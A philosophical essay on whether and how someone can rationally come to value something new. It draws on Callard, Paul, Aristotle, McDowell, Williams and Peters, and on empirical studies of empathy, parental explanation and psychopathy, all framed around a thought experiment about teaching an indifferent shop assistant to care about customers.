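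If the assistant begins to notice such things for itself, it needn't worry about why it started. A woman who joined a choir to meet men can come to love singing and keep going after she is married, even though she remembers why she joined. Similarly, the assistant could remember that it first visited the man for its reputation, and still go back to see how his hand is healing when nobody will hear of it. If it is no more moved after a year of Saturdays than it was on the first, it can decide to keep visiting for another year, but it has no direct control over whether the visits will change what it cares about.

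## How can someone rationally come to value something new?

The woman who joined a choir to meet men came to value something new without trying to, but some people set out to do so. They take a course on opera because they suspect there is more in the music than they can hear, or they start going to church before they believe very much. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and she thinks it is rational even though people who aspire can't yet see clearly what is good about what they are pursuing. If she is right, the manager could hope for an assistant that works at caring about strangers.

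### The dilemma of self-creation

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma that Galen Strawson used to attack the idea of moral responsibility. When someone acquires a value, it either follows from the values she already has or it doesn't. If it follows, she has only worked out what she was already committed to and hasn't acquired anything new. If it doesn't follow, nothing in her explains why she adopted it. It came to her by luck or through other people's influence, so acquiring it wasn't her own rational doing.

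Suppose a woman values her health and learns that swimming is good for it. If this makes her want to swim, she is only acting on a value she already had. If she used to hate swimming, getting over the hatred would be a more substantial change, but the health benefits wouldn't fully explain it, because she could also have resolved the conflict by caring less about her health. She may have given up the hatred because health mattered more to her than avoiding swimming, in which case she was still following her old values, but without some such reason her change was arbitrary.

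Callard accepts that working out the consequences of an old value can take years and leave a person very different, but asks how the woman came to value her health. The same dilemma applies to that change and to every earlier one, until we reach an infant who cannot create anything.

Plato's *Meno* contains a similar puzzle about knowledge. Meno asks how anyone can look for something if he has no idea what it is. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: a man can't inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he won't know what to look for. Socrates answers that the soul knew everything before birth and only has to recollect it. To demonstrate, he asks an enslaved boy with no training in geometry how to double the area of a square whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests sides of four feet, which would give sixteen square feet instead of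 eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. After Socrates questions him further, he sees that the doubled square's side is the diagonal of the original.

Few people now believe in recollection, but the boy's wrong answers show that the dilemma leaves out partial understanding. He understood enough about squares to recognise his mistakes before he could give the right answer. Callard thinks people can similarly be partway between not caring about something and caring about it. The comparison is imperfect because the boy could check his answers by counting squares, while someone who is halfway to loving opera has no such test.

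Callard also explains why endorsing a value isn't enough to make someone hold it. A woman may conclude that, as a feminist, she ought to value a kind of activism that doesn't appeal to her. She now thinks she falls short, but she still doesn't value the activism. She could train herself to value it, as people join a gym for their health and hope to start liking exercise. This can work, but the value that guides the training is one she already had. Callard borrows Jean Hampton's example of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He needed courage to do this, but he had very little to learn about what he wanted.

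### The music student

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would accept any method of getting one, while Jane would refuse a method that didn't also bring her closer to appreciating music. But Jane doesn't love music yet, so to get through a symphony she promises herself chocolate or imagines how she will look making an entrance at a concert hall.

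In Callard's explanation, Jane starts with a partial grasp of music's value. Something, perhaps one performance, has given her an inkling that music is worth her time. She can say little about why, since much of the pleasure lies in distinctions she can't yet hear.

The learner is also aware that her grasp of the new value is defective. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, quotes a passage in which Callard compares two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, but Anne wants to appreciate music more, so Callard thinks that only Anne has a reason to take a music class.

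Callard says Jane acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a better reason she doesn't yet fully grasp. It has two "faces". The proximate face is what appeals to her now, including the grade and the chocolate. The distal face is the value of music itself, as the person she is trying to become will appreciate it. Jane would overstate her love of music if she said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, but if she mentioned only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason rather than her own. Callard denies that Jane simply has both reasons side by side, because then she would already be a music lover, and it would be odd for her to take a beginners' class.

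Strawson's dilemma rests on two requirements. The new values must be connected to the old self, so that the change isn't random, and they must not derive from the old self's values, so that the change is real. Callard thinks these requirements conflict only if the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, as someone who makes a promise binds her future self. In her account, the later self sets the standard, so Jane's efforts go well or badly by the standards of the listener she hopes to become. Pinching yourself to stay awake at a concert is normally a sign that you don't appreciate the music. It makes sense as a response to the music only if you do it so that one day you can listen without pinching.

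Jane's present inkling causes her to listen, and her later appreciation only shows why listening was a good idea, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. But suppose Jane dies in the third week of the course. She surely had as good a reason to do her homework as the other students, even though no later Jane will exist to supply it. Callard could answer that the standard comes from the person Jane was trying to become, whether or not that person ever exists. Callard resists the conclusion that the value of music was therefore guiding Jane all along, because she thinks a beginner's response to music can be understood only in relation to a full response. That may be true, but other people's love of music would be enough to make sense of Jane pinching herself.

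### Why Callard denies that these reasons are internal

For Williams, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her present motives. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that proleptic reasons can't be internal in this sense, because learning to value something isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has. The proximate face of Jane's reason, which appeals to what she already values, fits Williams's account, because she does want a good grade. But as Callard explained in an interview with Richard Marshall, Jane is also embarrassed that she needs the grade to make her listen. Callard calls this dissatisfaction an attempt to acquire a desire rather than another desire. She compares Jane to an arrow in flight. A list of the arrow's positions at each instant leaves out its motion, just as a list of Jane's present desires leaves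 out what she is coming to value.

Williams's account of deliberation was broad, however, and included working out what would make for an entertaining evening. Callard replies that someone who wants such an evening already knows he is finishing his work in the afternoon to keep the evening free for whatever he chooses. He understands his aim even though it is general, whereas Jane doesn't understand hers and needs a teacher to tell her whether she is making progress. Callard also denies that imagination alone could bring Jane to fully appreciate the value of music, because what she can appreciate so far limits what she can imagine.

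If this is correct, Jane can't deliberate her way to a *full* appreciation of music before the course begins. An internalist can accept this, because he only needs to explain why she has reason to go to the next class, and she may be able to work that out from what she wants now.

### Choosing what one cannot assess

L. A. Paul raised a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change what she cares about. Paul's central example is becoming a parent. According to standard decision theory, a rational person estimates how good each possible outcome would be for her, weights these values by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. But a childless man may be unable to estimate how good parenthood would be for him, because he doesn't know what it is like.

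Even if he could, his preferences may change. Suppose he rates a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 3, but as a parent he would rate them at 2 and 9. His present ratings favour staying childless and his future ratings favour having the child, and decision theory doesn't settle which he should use. Oxford University Press (2021) summarises Paul as concluding that, on common assumptions, there may be no satisfactory reasons for such choices. Paul suggested that a person might choose the experience to discover who she would become. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) also ask whether people have any preferences to decide over, and if they don't, even the 6 and the 3 are doubtful.

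Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued in *Opting* (1980s) that decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions. In her later essay *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for ordinary objects but not for very small or very large ones. She used "opting" for big decisions that transform the person who makes them, and contrasted it with converting and with drifting, in which a person arrives at a new life through small steps without confronting the large choice. One man she described put off having children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring by his old standards, and was happy. It is hard to say whether he chose well, because he was pleased with the choice only after becoming someone his earlier self would have disliked.

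The indifferent assistant faces a similar choice if the manager asks it to become a seller who cares about strangers. The change will lose it some sales and bring it nothing it now values. If it did come to care, it would presumably be glad of the change.

Callard replies to Paul that few people make such a change in one decision. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, earlier writers assumed that deliberation ends in a simple decision to change, and that the change then unfolds by itself. Callard thinks the learning begins well before that decision. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that people thinking about having children watch other people's children and imagine life with their own. By the time they say "let's go for it", they have already begun to appreciate what parents value.

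This works better for music than for parenthood. Jane can drop the class, and if she stays, her enjoyment may grow a little each week. A man can babysit every Saturday for a year, but Wolfson points out that babysitters, unlike parents, go home. He adds that many parents describe being transformed the instant they met their newborn, which is hard to present as the result of gradual learning. Like Jane, the assistant can try something without committing itself to a new outlook. It can pay more attention to one customer today and see what it makes of that.

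### Does Jane need a special kind of reason?

Wolfson thinks Callard is right that Jane already partly grasps the new value, but that Callard's account of proleptic reasons leaves out this partial grasp, which was supposed to motivate Jane. As he reads Callard, a proleptic reason combines a reason Jane fully has, such as the grade, with one she doesn't have at all yet, because she will appreciate it only later.

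He describes a simpler Jane, who heard a piece that moved and puzzled her, or noticed that her friends were getting more from a concert than she was. She takes the class because she is curious and wants to hear what they hear. When her enthusiasm fades, she reminds herself of what first interested her. If someone asks why she is there, she can say so, and her answer is a perfectly good reason for a beginner to take a beginners' class, not a poor substitute for an expert's reason.

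Wolfson then considers Jane as Callard describes her, yawning through symphonies and bribing herself with chocolate. He suspects that she isn't much interested in music, but believes that cultivated people appreciate it and feels guilty that she doesn't. An internalist can explain such people too, because guilt and wounded vanity are ordinary motives. An internalist can also explain Anne, because if she differs from Sue in being dissatisfied with how much she enjoys music, that dissatisfaction is already part of her motivation.

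Callard might say that curiosity is too weak to justify years of effort. Katsafanas's experience of running suggests a reply. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge, so he set out to enjoy it. Running became easier, and he began to notice things he hadn't known he would like, such as feeling in control of his fatigue. His reasons changed along the way, but at each stage the reasons he could already appreciate were enough to justify the next run, and he ended up loving running for its own sake.

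Katsafanas also questions whether ignorance of one's goal makes aspiration special. People often act for reasons without understanding their goals well, as when someone argues with a friend and doesn't notice how much old resentment is involved. Katsafanas doesn't think a reason needs two faces just because its parts can't be separated. A tennis player wants to win, but not against a child, and he wants a challenge, but not from stones in his shoes. He has the ordinary goal of beating a good opponent.

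These objections seem to me stronger than Callard's case for a new kind of reason, but they leave most of her answer to Strawson intact. Katsafanas came to love running by pursuing something he partly understood and finding more in it than he expected, so he neither deduced that love from his wish to clear his head nor acquired it at random.

### Is an inkling already a little of the value?

Someone who accepts the strong reading of "presupposes" may think Wolfson's Jane supports it, because she was interested in music from the start and the class only increased a value she already had.

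A learner who already cares a little about something can still come to value it, just as someone who knows ten words of Portuguese can still learn the language. Valuing something requires lasting concern, and one evening's curiosity is much less than that. The original dilemma assumed that a learner who already cares about a value has nothing left to acquire, which is plausible only if caring is all or nothing. If caring comes in degrees, a teacher can start from a small amount and help the learner acquire a great deal more, which supports the weak reading.

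Someone may be able to start from a different value, rather than from a small amount of the new one. Callard told Marshall that anyone who tries to acquire a new desire must have "some old desire" that points roughly in its direction. Her example is Socrates' conversation with Alcibiades, a young Athenian so ambitious that he would rather die than rule only the Greeks. Without criticising the ambition, Socrates tries to show Alcibiades that he really wants wisdom. Callard says that the new desire can be a fuller expression of the old one rather than a means of satisfying it.

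Claims about what someone "really" wanted are hard to test. If Alcibiades had become a philosopher, his ambition would look like an early form of the love of wisdom. He went back to politics instead, and one could just as easily say he really wanted power. Wolfson, who discusses Alcibiades' drunken speech in Plato's *Symposium*, thinks Socrates made Alcibiades ashamed of his life without giving him any taste for philosophy. A desire that can lead in several directions may give a teacher a starting point, but it doesn't determine what the learner will come to value.

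Callard's account also largely leaves unexplained where the inkling comes from. She accepts that aspiration starts before the aspirant has control over it, and Wolfson argues that the first impulse comes from outside, as it does when someone falls in love. So even if Callard is otherwise right, people acquire new values rationally only after something has caught their interest, and that first step may not be a response to reasons. This is more of a problem for a theory of self-creation than for teaching, since a teacher can be the outside influence that catches a learner's interest.

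### A learner who misses nothing

The indifferent assistant is not an aspirant. Jane knows that other people hear something she doesn't. The assistant knows that other people care about strangers, but it doesn't think it is missing anything, just as most people don't feel they are missing out on stamp collecting. It resembles the boy in the *Meno* when he was still sure the answer was four feet. Socrates claimed that becoming perplexed did the boy good, because he would then be glad to search for an answer he had thought he already had.

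The manager could try to perplex the assistant by appealing to its concern for accuracy. She asks it which of this week's customers are likely to have trouble with their heaters, and it answers from the fault rates. Then she asks the colleague who handles complaints, who names a man whose hands shook when he paid, because she expects him to struggle with the dial. If the colleague keeps being right where the assistant is wrong, the assistant has evidence that she notices things it doesn't, and a reason to learn to notice them.

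By its own standards, the assistant so far lacks only information. It could add shaking hands to its list of risk factors and improve its predictions without caring any more about the man. To begin aspiring, it would have to suspect that his trouble with the dial matters in a way it hasn't yet understood. The manager can't produce that suspicion just by telling the assistant that the trouble matters, but she can tell it where to look. "Watch his face when he can't turn it off" is a better lesson than another figure about burns, because it directs the assistant to what she wants it to respond to.

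If the assistant begins to respond, it will still need the manager's help. In Callard's view, an aspirant can't leave the valuing to a teacher the way a patient leaves medical knowledge to her doctor. The patient only wants to be cured, but the aspirant is trying to learn to value something herself. She relies on her teacher less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. In the meantime, she may pay too much attention to her own progress. Callard describes a person trying to become kind who hurts somebody and is distracted from their pain by the thought of how hard she has been working on her empathy. Wolfson doubts that this is typical, because people who are making a friend usually think about the friend. But an assistant that took up kindness to please the manager could easily be thinking about its performance while the man struggles with his heater.

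It may also be unclear whether the assistant is trying to care or only pretending to. Thomason gives the example of a woman at a yoga class who can't tell whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself that she does. Her friends can't tell either, and social pressure to like healthy things makes it harder. The manager could look for the difference between Brad and Jane by offering the assistant a shortcut, such as software that predicts accidents better than anyone watching customers can. An assistant that wanted only accuracy would then have no reason to watch them, while one that had begun to care might still look up when the man with the shaking hands came in. But an assistant might also look up because the manager was watching, so she would learn more from what it did while she was away.

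## Does upbringing have to come before argument?

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lectures on ethics help only people who already have good habits. A teacher who first tells a learner where to look and explains later follows the order he recommended. If he was right, the manager who tells an indifferent assistant "It will burn the buyer" is giving a good reason too early.

### Aristotle's students

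In the last chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says, borrowing from the poet Theognis, that if arguments were enough to make men good, they would have earned very great rewards. He thinks arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble. But most people, he says, avoid bad acts only because they fear punishment, and they have no idea of what is noble because they have never tasted it. He doubts that any argument could change them. He thinks habit must first prepare the learner's soul, as a farmer prepares soil for seed, by teaching the learner to enjoy and hate the right things.

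Near the beginning of the work, Aristotle explains why students need this preparation. Ethics has to start from what the student knows, and he must already know that certain acts are noble or just. Someone with a good upbringing has these starting points or can easily get them. Aristotle refers everyone else to Hesiod, who ranks the man who works everything out for himself above the man who takes good advice to heart, and calls the man who does neither useless. The indifferent assistant is hard to place in this ranking because it follows the manager's advice without taking it to heart.

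Aristotle says that his audience must already love what the lectures recommend, but he says this only about teaching by argument. He thought that people could acquire this love without argument, so his view does not commit him to the strong reading of "presupposes".

### How habit could teach a value

*Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) reconstructs that other way. Aristotle calls the student's starting point "the that" and its explanation "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that particular acts are just or noble in particular circumstances. He needn't have a rule that covers them, and Aristotle didn't think any neat set of rules could. Someone who also has "the because" understands why those acts are just or noble, and can work out what to do in unfamiliar situations.

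Aristotle says that we get some starting points by induction, some by perception and some by habituation. Burnyeat concludes that practice can be a way of finding something out. Suppose a girl's parents tell her that it is fair to share her sweets, and make sure that she does. At first she takes their word for it. Later she finds that she likes sharing because it is fair, and would like it even if nobody praised her. She can then say "I've learned that it's fair to share" and mean more by it than a child who has merely heard it. She still can't explain why it is fair, but the judgment has become her own. In Burnyeat's view, learning that just acts are worth doing for their own sake can't be separated from learning to enjoy them because they are just.

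This explanation may be circular. If the girl enjoys sharing *because it is fair*, she already cares about fairness, so the enjoyment can't be what made her care. Perhaps she at first enjoys her sister's grin, or the game they play afterwards, and comes to care about fairness through these. Just acts are also often unpleasant. People usually enjoy singing more as they get better at it, but a man who gets better at paying his debts needn't enjoy it any more. Aristotle admits that acting bravely isn't always pleasant, except insofar as the act achieves its end.

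Other passages in the *Ethics* suggest that much of this learning comes through pain. Aristotle contrasts people who obey only fear with people who feel shame, and thinks that people who regret what they did can still improve. A child who has made her sister cry and wishes she hadn't may learn more from that than from a month of enjoying sharing. On either account, the child learns from how she feels about what she has done, but the indifferent assistant might do the right thing every day and feel nothing about it.

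### What argument adds

Aristotle still thought his lectures were worth giving. Burnyeat describes them as being for someone who already wants to act well and enjoys it, but needs a deeper understanding of what to do and why. The philosopher Richard Sorabji adds that the student gets a fuller and clearer conception of the good life, based on an account of human nature.

Suppose a second shop assistant grew up in a kind family and would feel sick at selling the faulty heater. One January, a pensioner with no heating begs her to sell it to him because he can't afford another. Her upbringing makes her unwilling to let him get burned, but also unwilling to leave him in the cold. If she understands that burns matter because they could ruin his health, she can see that the cold matters for the same reason. She may then look for a safe way to keep him warm, rather than just decide whether to sell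 him the heater. The same understanding might also help her notice that she has always been more careful with well-dressed customers, though nobody taught her to be.

Burnyeat thinks this understanding also gives the student a new and more reflective motive for acting well. So argument can motivate people who already care, as well as inform them. But the manager can't give the indifferent assistant this motive with the same lecture, because the assistant has no feeling about the pensioner for the lecture to explain or correct.

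Aristotle puts habits strictly before reasons. That order may suit a lecture course better than a family, because parents usually explain while they train. A father who takes a toy from his son and returns it to its crying owner will probably say "Look, she's sad" as he does it. Aristotle gives no evidence that this remark has no effect until the habit is complete.

### McDowell on conversion

If upbringing can show people reasons that argument couldn't, it may also answer Williams's objection that people can't deliberate their way to a reason unconnected with their existing motives. McDowell replied in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995) that they needn't come to recognise the reason by deliberating.

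Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, gives the example of a man who watches somebody drop a wallet and sees no reason to return it. McDowell would say that there is a reason, and that the man would see it if he had had a decent upbringing. Since he didn't, it may take "something like a conversion" to make him see it. Cadilha quotes McDowell's description of this change as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly". On this view, it matters whether the man now sees the situation correctly, not whether he reasoned his way there.

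People do learn to perceive things in this way. An apprentice piano tuner may at first hear no difference between a string that is in tune and one that is slightly flat. After months of working with an experienced tuner, she hears the difference immediately. She did not learn to hear it through argument, and the string was flat before she could tell.

But a tuner can check her ear against an electronic meter, and Cadilha objects that McDowell offers no comparable check on moral perception. The right reasons are those that a well-brought-up person sees, and other well-brought-up people decide who counts as one. Owen Wingrave's family could say that he would see why he should join the army if he had absorbed their values properly. McDowell accepts that nobody can inspect all their values from the outside, but he thinks people can use some of their values to criticise others. Cadilha doubts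 that such criticism can get far beyond the tradition the critic was raised in.

That seems too pessimistic. Owen's relatives presumably also value telling the truth and looking after the young, and they could use these values to question what they say about war and come to doubt that Owen should enlist. But this kind of criticism needs some value to start from, so it couldn't make the indifferent assistant care about buyers.

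Cadilha also reports Axel Honneth's objection that, if McDowell is right, rational argument won't give a moral sensibility to someone with the wrong upbringing, just as it won't make someone enjoy twelve-tone music. This is a weak criticism of McDowell, because the claim about argument may be true. But McDowell's view does make seeing moral reasons largely a matter of luck, and Cadilha notes that it leaves us unable to accuse people who had bad luck of being irrational.

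### Williams's answer

Williams replied to McDowell in the same volume, arguing that we can't find out what a person has reason to do by asking what an ideally virtuous person would do. A temperate man can safely spend the evening in a bar, but someone who knows that he drinks too much has good reason to stay away. Williams added that moralists have long warned people against this sort of "moral weightlifting".

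McDowell could answer that a virtuous person would consider the drinker's weakness when advising him. But Williams objected more generally that when we say someone has a reason, we should be telling him something about *himself*, and on McDowell's account we seem to be telling him only how a better person would see things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that if "virtuous" just means responsive to all one's reasons, then it is trivially true that a virtuous person would be moved by them.

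Williams and McDowell disagree less about people whose upbringing has succeeded. Williams thought that a person's reasons depend on her motives, but Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, points out that Williams's later work doesn't require her to think about those motives when she deliberates. A woman who returns a wallet thinks "He'll need this", not "I have a disposition to care whether people get their wallets back". Williams would say that her upbringing has made this way of thinking part of her motivational set, and McDowell would say that it has enabled her to see a reason to return the wallet. They still disagree about whether she had that reason before she was brought up this way.

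Queloz also discusses Miranda Fricker's development of an idea from Williams's remarks on blame, that a claim about someone's reasons can help make itself true. Parents often make such claims. A mother may say "You don't want to hurt your brother" to a boy who plainly does. He wants her good opinion, so he tries to be the boy she describes, and in time he may become that boy.

### Learning without inferring

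If an electrical fault, rather than reasoning, made the indifferent assistant care about buyers, the assistant wouldn't have learned anything from the manager's justification, even if the justification was sound and it could now see its force.

But suppose the manager says "because it will burn the buyer" every time she takes a heater off the shelf, and the assistant spends its Saturdays with the colleague who handles complaints. For months it treats her words only as information. Then, after visiting the man who couldn't open his post, it thinks of him when the manager mentions burns. The assistant hasn't inferred its concern from any premise, but it knew what to attend to in the man's trouble because of her words, and it now acts on the reason she gave. It seems right to say that it learned the value partly from the justification, though the justification alone would not have been enough.

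This also explains why learning takes more than a good result. The reason the manager gave has to help explain how the assistant came to care, and the assistant has to end up responding to that reason. The electrical fault case meets only the second condition. A warning about lawsuits might lead the assistant to pull the same heaters but would meet neither condition.

### Peters's paradox

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, described a paradox of moral education in *Reason and Habit* (1963). Moral education aims to produce adults who think for themselves and act on reasons they understand. But children can't yet follow those reasons in the years that shape them most, so their parents have to teach them by habit and instruction. Peters wrote that children must enter the palace of reason through the courtyard of habit and tradition. Yet training people to do as they are told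 seems a strange way to make them independent.

The idea that habit can prepare a child to reason looks less strange if habits can involve thought. Sorabji argues that habituation, as Aristotle understood it, isn't mindless, because the learner has to assess each situation and see what it calls for. A child can't learn to be kind by repeating one movement, as she might learn to brush her teeth, because comforting her brother may mean picking him up on one occasion and leaving him alone on another. Peters also thought that parents can teach habits without stunting the child's later ability to reason about them.

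A second worry is that teaching values before reasons is indoctrination. Ivan Snook, in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), defined indoctrination as teaching something while intending the pupil to believe it regardless of the evidence. A father who stops his two-year-old from biting before she can understand why needn't intend that, and may look forward to her asking for reasons. Michael Hand, in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), separates shaping a child's feelings and dispositions from giving her beliefs, and treats indoctrination as a fault in how beliefs are given. But parents can still do wrong by shaping feelings. Most people would object to a father who trained his daughter to feel disgust at foreigners, even if he never told her anything false.

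The usual reply is that learners can later endorse or reject what they were taught. Suppose a boy's parents taught him to share his toys and to finish everything on his plate. At fifteen he asks why. Sharing still makes sense to him when he thinks about the other children. He learns that the rule about the plate came from his grandmother's memories of rationing, and he drops it. He didn't choose either rule as a child, but he has now examined both and could have rejected either.

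The reply is weaker than it looks, because the parents who taught the boy the rules also shaped how he judges them. If they had also taught him that doubting them was disloyal, he would probably have endorsed both rules, and we would learn little from his endorsement. So it matters whether his upbringing left him able to reject what he was taught. A parent who gives reasons early, even before the child fully understands them, may help by showing the child that one can ask about rules.

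If a learner acquired a value without being persuaded by reasons, endorsing it later doesn't change that. A man of forty may rightly endorse the honesty his parents drilled into him when he was four, but the argument he now gives for it doesn't explain how he became honest.

### Concern before explanation

Aristotle and Peters both put training before argument. Neither says much about what children care about before training begins, and psychologists have since tried to find out. Martin Hoffman, who studied empathy and moral development, thought that a baby who hears another baby cry at first becomes distressed herself, and does not begin to feel concern for the other child until her second year.

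More recent studies suggest that concern starts earlier. In *Empathy Development from 8 to 16 Months* (2011), Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler followed 37 infants, who saw their mothers pretend to hurt themselves and watched a film of a crying baby. At eight and ten months, many showed moderate concern, looking worried or making sympathetic sounds, and apparently trying to work out what was wrong. Few became distressed themselves. Attempts to help were rare in the first year and grew much more common in the second. *Caring Babies* (2021), a study of 165 infants by Davidov and colleagues, reported signs of concern as early as three months.

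Researchers have to infer a baby's concern from its face and sounds, and a furrowed brow on a three-month-old might express puzzlement. Older children provide better evidence. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello measured the pupils of 36 two-year-olds, since pupils widen with arousal, as the children watched an adult who needed help (*Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, 2012). The children's pupils were smaller afterwards if the adult got help than if nobody helped, and it made little difference whether the child or someone else helped. The children seemed to want the adult to get help, rather than credit for helping.

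One famous finding about infants has not held up well. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 28 infants, aged six or ten months, a puppet-like shape struggling up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. Afterwards, 26 of the infants reached for the helper. In 2025, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published a replication by 37 laboratories with 567 infants. About 49% of those who saw this scene chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. The experiment tested whether infants prefer helpers, not whether they feel concern, so the new result doesn't contradict the other studies. But the failed replication is a good reason to be careful with findings from a few dozen babies.

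Even on a cautious view, many children show concern well before they could understand a sentence like "It hurts him", so explanation can't have created that first concern. It may still be learned, since an eight-month-old has had eight months of people comforting her. It is also narrow. The infants responded to a mother or a crying baby in front of them, whereas someone who sells a faulty heater won't be there when it burns the buyer.

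### What parents' explanations do

Hoffman thought that parents' explanations helped to widen this concern. He used the term "induction" for responding to a child's misbehaviour by explaining how it affected the victim. He contrasted induction with power assertion, which includes hitting, threatening and taking away privileges, and with love withdrawal, in which the parent ignores the child or acts coldly.

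In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied more than 400 seventh-grade children in the United States. They asked the children, and some of the parents, how the parents dealt with misbehaviour. They had the children finish stories about someone who had done wrong, to measure guilt, and asked classmates which children were considerate. In middle-class families, children whose mothers often used induction and seldom used power assertion tended to score higher on the moral measures. Love withdrawal had no consistent relation to these measures. In working-class families, they found few clear relations between discipline and the moral measures.

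The middle-class result could also reflect the child's influence on the mother. A considerate child listens when his mother explains, so she keeps explaining, while a mother whose child laughs at explanations may end up shouting. Parents and children also share genes, so an empathic parent may both explain more and have a more empathic child.

Studies of how the explanations work have the same problem. Julia Krevans and John Gibbs (1996) studied 78 young adolescents and found that those whose parents used more induction were more empathic and more helpful. Differences in empathy statistically accounted for the link between induction and helpfulness. Hoffman's theory predicts this pattern, but so does the theory that empathic children prompt their parents to explain more.

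The effects are also small when researchers pool many studies. Tracy Wong, Chiaki Konishi and Xiaoxue Kong combined 124 studies in *Parenting and Prosocial Behaviors* (2021) and found a correlation of about 0.17 between authoritative parenting and children's helpful behaviour. Differences in parenting therefore account for about 3% of the differences in how helpfully children behave. Authoritative parenting includes warmth and firm rules as well as explanations, so we can't tell from this figure what the explanations contribute.

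Following children over time gives a better idea of what comes first. Daniel Choe, Sheryl Olson and Arnold Sameroff (2013) followed 241 children from age three to ten. Children whose mothers used more induction with them at three had fewer behaviour problems at five and a half. But children also influenced their parents, since three-year-olds whose teachers reported more problems received more physical punishment later. The study measured aggression and disobedience, and a child can become less aggressive without caring about other people.

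Concetta Pastorelli and colleagues (2016) studied helpful behaviour itself in 1,105 pairs of mothers and children from eight countries. Over two years, positive discipline did not predict how helpful the children became, but children who were more helpful at nine had better relationships with their mothers a year later. This doesn't refute Hoffman, since parents may have most of their influence before that age, but it shows that reverse causation is a real possibility.

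Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides which child hears which explanation. Nancy Eisenberg-Berg and Elizabeth Geisheker (1979) let third- and fourth-graders earn money and gave them a chance to donate some of it in private. Children who had heard an adult describe how happy the gift would make poor children gave more than children who had heard no such appeal. Telling them that people ought to give was less effective. The more effective justification probably worked by making the poor children vivid to listeners who were already disposed to care, since a few sentences seem unlikely to create compassion in a child who had none.

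### Creating concern or directing it

Hoffman thought induction works in the same way. A boy who has just taken a toy from a girl is thinking about the toy. His mother makes him look at the girl, who is crying, and tells him it is because of what he did. If he feels some of the girl's distress and sees that he caused it, he feels guilty. Hoffman thought that after many such episodes the boy remembers the lesson but forgets who taught it, so concern for the victim feels like his own idea.

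He also thought the mother has to apply some pressure, because the boy would rather play than listen, but not so much that she frightens him, because then he will think about himself. An earlier study by Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King (1979) supports the claim that some pressure helps. They trained the mothers of 16 toddlers to record what happened whenever someone was upset. Toddlers were more likely to comfort people and make amends if their mothers explained the harm with strong feeling. Calm, neutral explanations seemed to have little effect. With only 16 families, the study is no more than suggestive, but it fits the idea that an explanation has to engage a child's feelings as well as inform him.

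On this evidence, explanation mostly directs concern that children already have, but this may still help them acquire new values. A baby who frowns when her mother cries doesn't yet value other people's welfare in the full sense. If at ten she gives up her pocket money for children she will never meet, she may well have come to value it. If explanations helped bring about that change, they helped her acquire a value she didn't have, as the weak reading allows.

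The studies include very few children who lacked concern at the start, so they support the weak reading less firmly than they might seem to. They show that explanation can build on concern a child already has, but leave open what it would do for a child who had none.

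## What does the evidence say about people who lack concern, and about moral argument?

Nearly all children have some concern for others, so it is hard to study in them whether explanation can create concern where there is none. Adults with psychopathy are closer to the indifferent assistant. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, shallow emotions, manipulation and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. Researchers usually diagnose it by interviewing prisoners or patients, reading their files and scoring them on the 20 items of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised.

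Philosophers are interested in psychopathy because it might be a counterexample to motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation. An internalist can reply that people with psychopathy don't judge sincerely, as she would say of the unmoved professor of ethics. So it matters whether people with psychopathy make the same moral judgments as everyone else.

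### The moral/conventional test

The best-known test of this began as a test for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that even three-year-olds think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling hair is wrong even with the teacher's permission. They treat the rule against talking as conventional, because an authority can lift it, and the rule against pulling hair as moral.

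In 1995, James Blair gave a version of the test to 20 patients in British secure hospitals, half of whom had psychopathy. The psychopathic patients treated conventional rules as moral, and tended to say that breaking them would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventional. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did when explaining why harmful acts were wrong.

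Blair thought psychopaths lacked a response that most children have, which is to stop what they are doing when they see someone in distress. Without it, they would not come to see that suffering counts against an act even when an authority permits it. Quigley (2015), in *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*, concludes from such findings that psychopaths tend not to grasp that rules against harm exist to protect people's welfare. An assistant without this understanding could know the rule about faulty heaters and take it no more seriously than the rule about wearing a name badge.

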